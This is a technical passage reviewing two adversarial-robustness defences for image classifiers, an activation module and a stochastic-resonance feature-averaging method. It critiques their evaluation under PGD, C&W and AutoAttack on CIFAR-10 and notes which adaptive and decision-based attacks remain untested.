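The loss may explain the difference between attacks. PGD and FGSM use cross-entropy, and the module's effect at inference is large under both. C&W uses a margin between logits, and switching the module on adds only 0.7 points under that attack. The module also makes the network less confident. When hundred-step PGD succeeded, the plain network gave its wrong answer an average probability of 64%, compared with 44% for the network with the module. Spreading the remaining probability over many classes may weaken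 cross-entropy attacks, as it perhaps did on Feature Scatter. Nobody has tested this explanation on the module. Running targeted PGD with the module on and off would test it and take little compute.

Gonçalves and colleagues also trained versions with other masks and scaling formulas. Replacing the soft mask with a hard threshold lowered accuracy by 6.4 points under twenty-step PGD but only 0.45 points under AutoAttack. When a linear formula replaced the logarithms, the drops were 6.7 and 0.43 points. PGD scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the soft mask and the logarithms improve accuracy under AutoAttack.

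On CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 3.4 points across both network sizes and all three training methods (ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART). The ensemble gain was larger in all six cases, at 2.7 to 5.0 points.

Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, show why the ensemble is not a sufficient test. Both suppress channels that seem vulnerable to attack. On the ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, CAS gained 0.9 points in the ensemble but lost 0.9 under AutoAttack, and CIFS gained 1.5 but lost 0.6.

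### Gradients through the module

Every operation in the module is differentiable, so PGD and AutoAttack can compute gradients through the whole network without an approximation such as BPDA. Gonçalves and colleagues designed it this way because k-winners-take-all had masked gradients.

The mask is differentiable, but its gradient can still be of little use to an attacker. The mask's slope is 2.5 when $z_c+g_c$ is 0 but only about 0.0005 when it is 1, more than 5,000 times smaller. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore gets almost no guidance on how to switch a channel from masked to unmasked, unless that channel is already close to switching. This is a possible source of gradient masking, but the published tests don't show whether it affects the result.

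The paper does not specify whether the module still draws the noise $g_c$ at inference. If it does, the classifier is randomised, and a valid test needs the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers. Otherwise, the standard version is suitable.

The network passed three of the usual checks for masking (more PGD steps, larger budgets and a comparison with Square Attack), but these can be inconclusive. Gonçalves and colleagues also took the steady gap between the plain and modified networks as evidence of real robustness. The gap was 9.5 points at both 20 and 100 PGD steps, but this was more than three times the gain under AutoAttack, so its steadiness is weak evidence that it measures the real gain in robustness.

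### Stochastic resonance

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that requires no training and can be added to an existing network. It adapts stochastic resonance, a signal-processing technique that recovers detail lost in rounding. The technique disturbs a signal slightly in several ways, rounds each version, and averages the results. Lao and colleagues use small image shifts as the disturbances, hoping that an adversarial perturbation will affect each shifted copy differently and partly average out.

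The program shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to $d$ in each direction, which makes $(2d+1)^2$ copies, or 9 for $d=1$ and 49 for $d=3$. It runs each copy through the network up to a chosen layer, shifts the resulting features back into place, and averages them:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i^{-1}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is one of the $N$ shifts, $g_i^{-1}$ reverses it, and $\phi$ is the part of the network before the chosen layer. The remaining layers then process the averaged features once.

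On CIFAR-10, the defence averages the features of the shifted copies after the last convolutional block. A ResNet-18 then averages each channel over all positions and applies a linear layer. Both of these steps are linear, so the result is the same as averaging the logits of the shifted copies, apart from small effects at the edges. The CIFAR-10 version is therefore very similar to the method in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-Time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), which combines a network's outputs for several transformed copies of an image. Realigning the features matters more in an earlier layer. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, Lao and colleagues got the best results after the second of its four blocks.

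The next table shows their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Informed" means the attacker knew every shift and used the gradients from all the shifted copies.

| Attack | No shifts | With shifts | Gain | With shifts, informed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.21 | 61.02 | +4.81 | 58.81 | +2.60 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22 | 56.08 | +7.86 | 53.58 | +5.36 |
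| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37 | 55.17 | +8.80 | 52.39 | +6.02 |
| C&W | 47.38 | 55.53 | +8.15 | 52.73 | +5.35 |
| Ensemble | 45.90 | 53.68 | +7.78 | 50.95 | +5.05 |
| AutoAttack | 44.11 | 49.78 | +5.67 | not given | |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.02% to 84.93%. The informed attack is a real adaptive test, though the defence's own designers ran it. It cut the ensemble gain by about a third, from 7.78 to 5.05 points, and took eight times as long with hundred-step PGD. The lower figure is a fairer estimate because the attacker could use the full gradients of both networks.

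The AutoAttack row appears in a later revision of the paper. The paper gives no AutoAttack figure for the informed attacker, so the 49.78% presumably comes from images that AutoAttack built without the shifts. This is still lower than the informed ensemble's 50.95%, and running AutoAttack through the shifts would probably lower it further. If Lao and colleagues tested the defence on AutoAttack's saved images without changing its default, the images on which the attack had failed were unaltered, as in Kang's test.

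The results against an informed attacker are for the ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, where that attacker reduced the gain from the shifts by 2.73 points. On a wide TRADES network, the shifts raised ensemble accuracy from 53.38% to 56.28% against an attacker who ignored them. The same 2.73-point loss would reduce the TRADES gain from 2.90 points to 0.17, but the two networks may well respond differently.

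Some of the largest gains were on networks without adversarial training. With 49 shifted copies, the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, a design without convolutions, rose from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under FGSM stayed at about 74% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, which suggests that FGSM, at least, was a poor test of the defended network. The table for this network has no informed results. In the 2022 study, Shi's and Yoon's defences also appeared to raise the accuracy of undefended networks from zero to between 50% and 70%, but most of that gain disappeared under better attacks.

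### Which attacks the two defences have faced

Both papers test more than PGD, but large gaps remain.

| Test | Activation module | Stochastic resonance |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Gain of 3.00 points | Gain of 5.67, probably not through the shifts |
| Decision-based attack | None, so no query budget | None, so no query budget |
| Hidden-layer attack | None | One, described below |
| Yao et al.'s A3 | None | None |
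| Liu et al.'s A3 | None | None |
| Attack written for the defence | None | PGD, FGSM and C&W through all the shifts |

Square Attack doesn't count as decision-based because it needs the network's scores. The hidden-layer test in the stochastic resonance paper used a feature-space attack other than NAA or LAFEAT. The shifts raised accuracy under this attack from 2.14% without a defence to 12.36%. Lao and colleagues limited the size of the attack's changes but do not state the limit, so these figures can't be compared with the other robust accuracies.

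It is unknown whether either gain would persist under the missing attacks. The failures of 2022 are only a rough guide, because all nine of those defences ran an iterative algorithm for each image, which made them slow and awkward to attack. The activation module adds less than 1% to a ResNet-18's computation, and a fixed set of shifts gives a deterministic network with usable gradients. Both should therefore be much easier to test properly, provided the module's noise is off at inference.

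A decision-based attack would be especially useful for testing the activation module, because the module changes the network's confidence so much. The earlier RayS tests suggest a budget of at least 10,000 queries per image. Running RayS with the module on and then off would show whether the module makes images harder to misclassify or mainly hinders cross-entropy attacks. For stochastic resonance, the most important missing test is the full AutoAttack through every shifted copy, which would take roughly 9 to 49 times the usual compute.

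As of early October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of either defence. The activation module's code is public, and Lao and colleagues have promised to release theirs along with the adversarial images from their tests.
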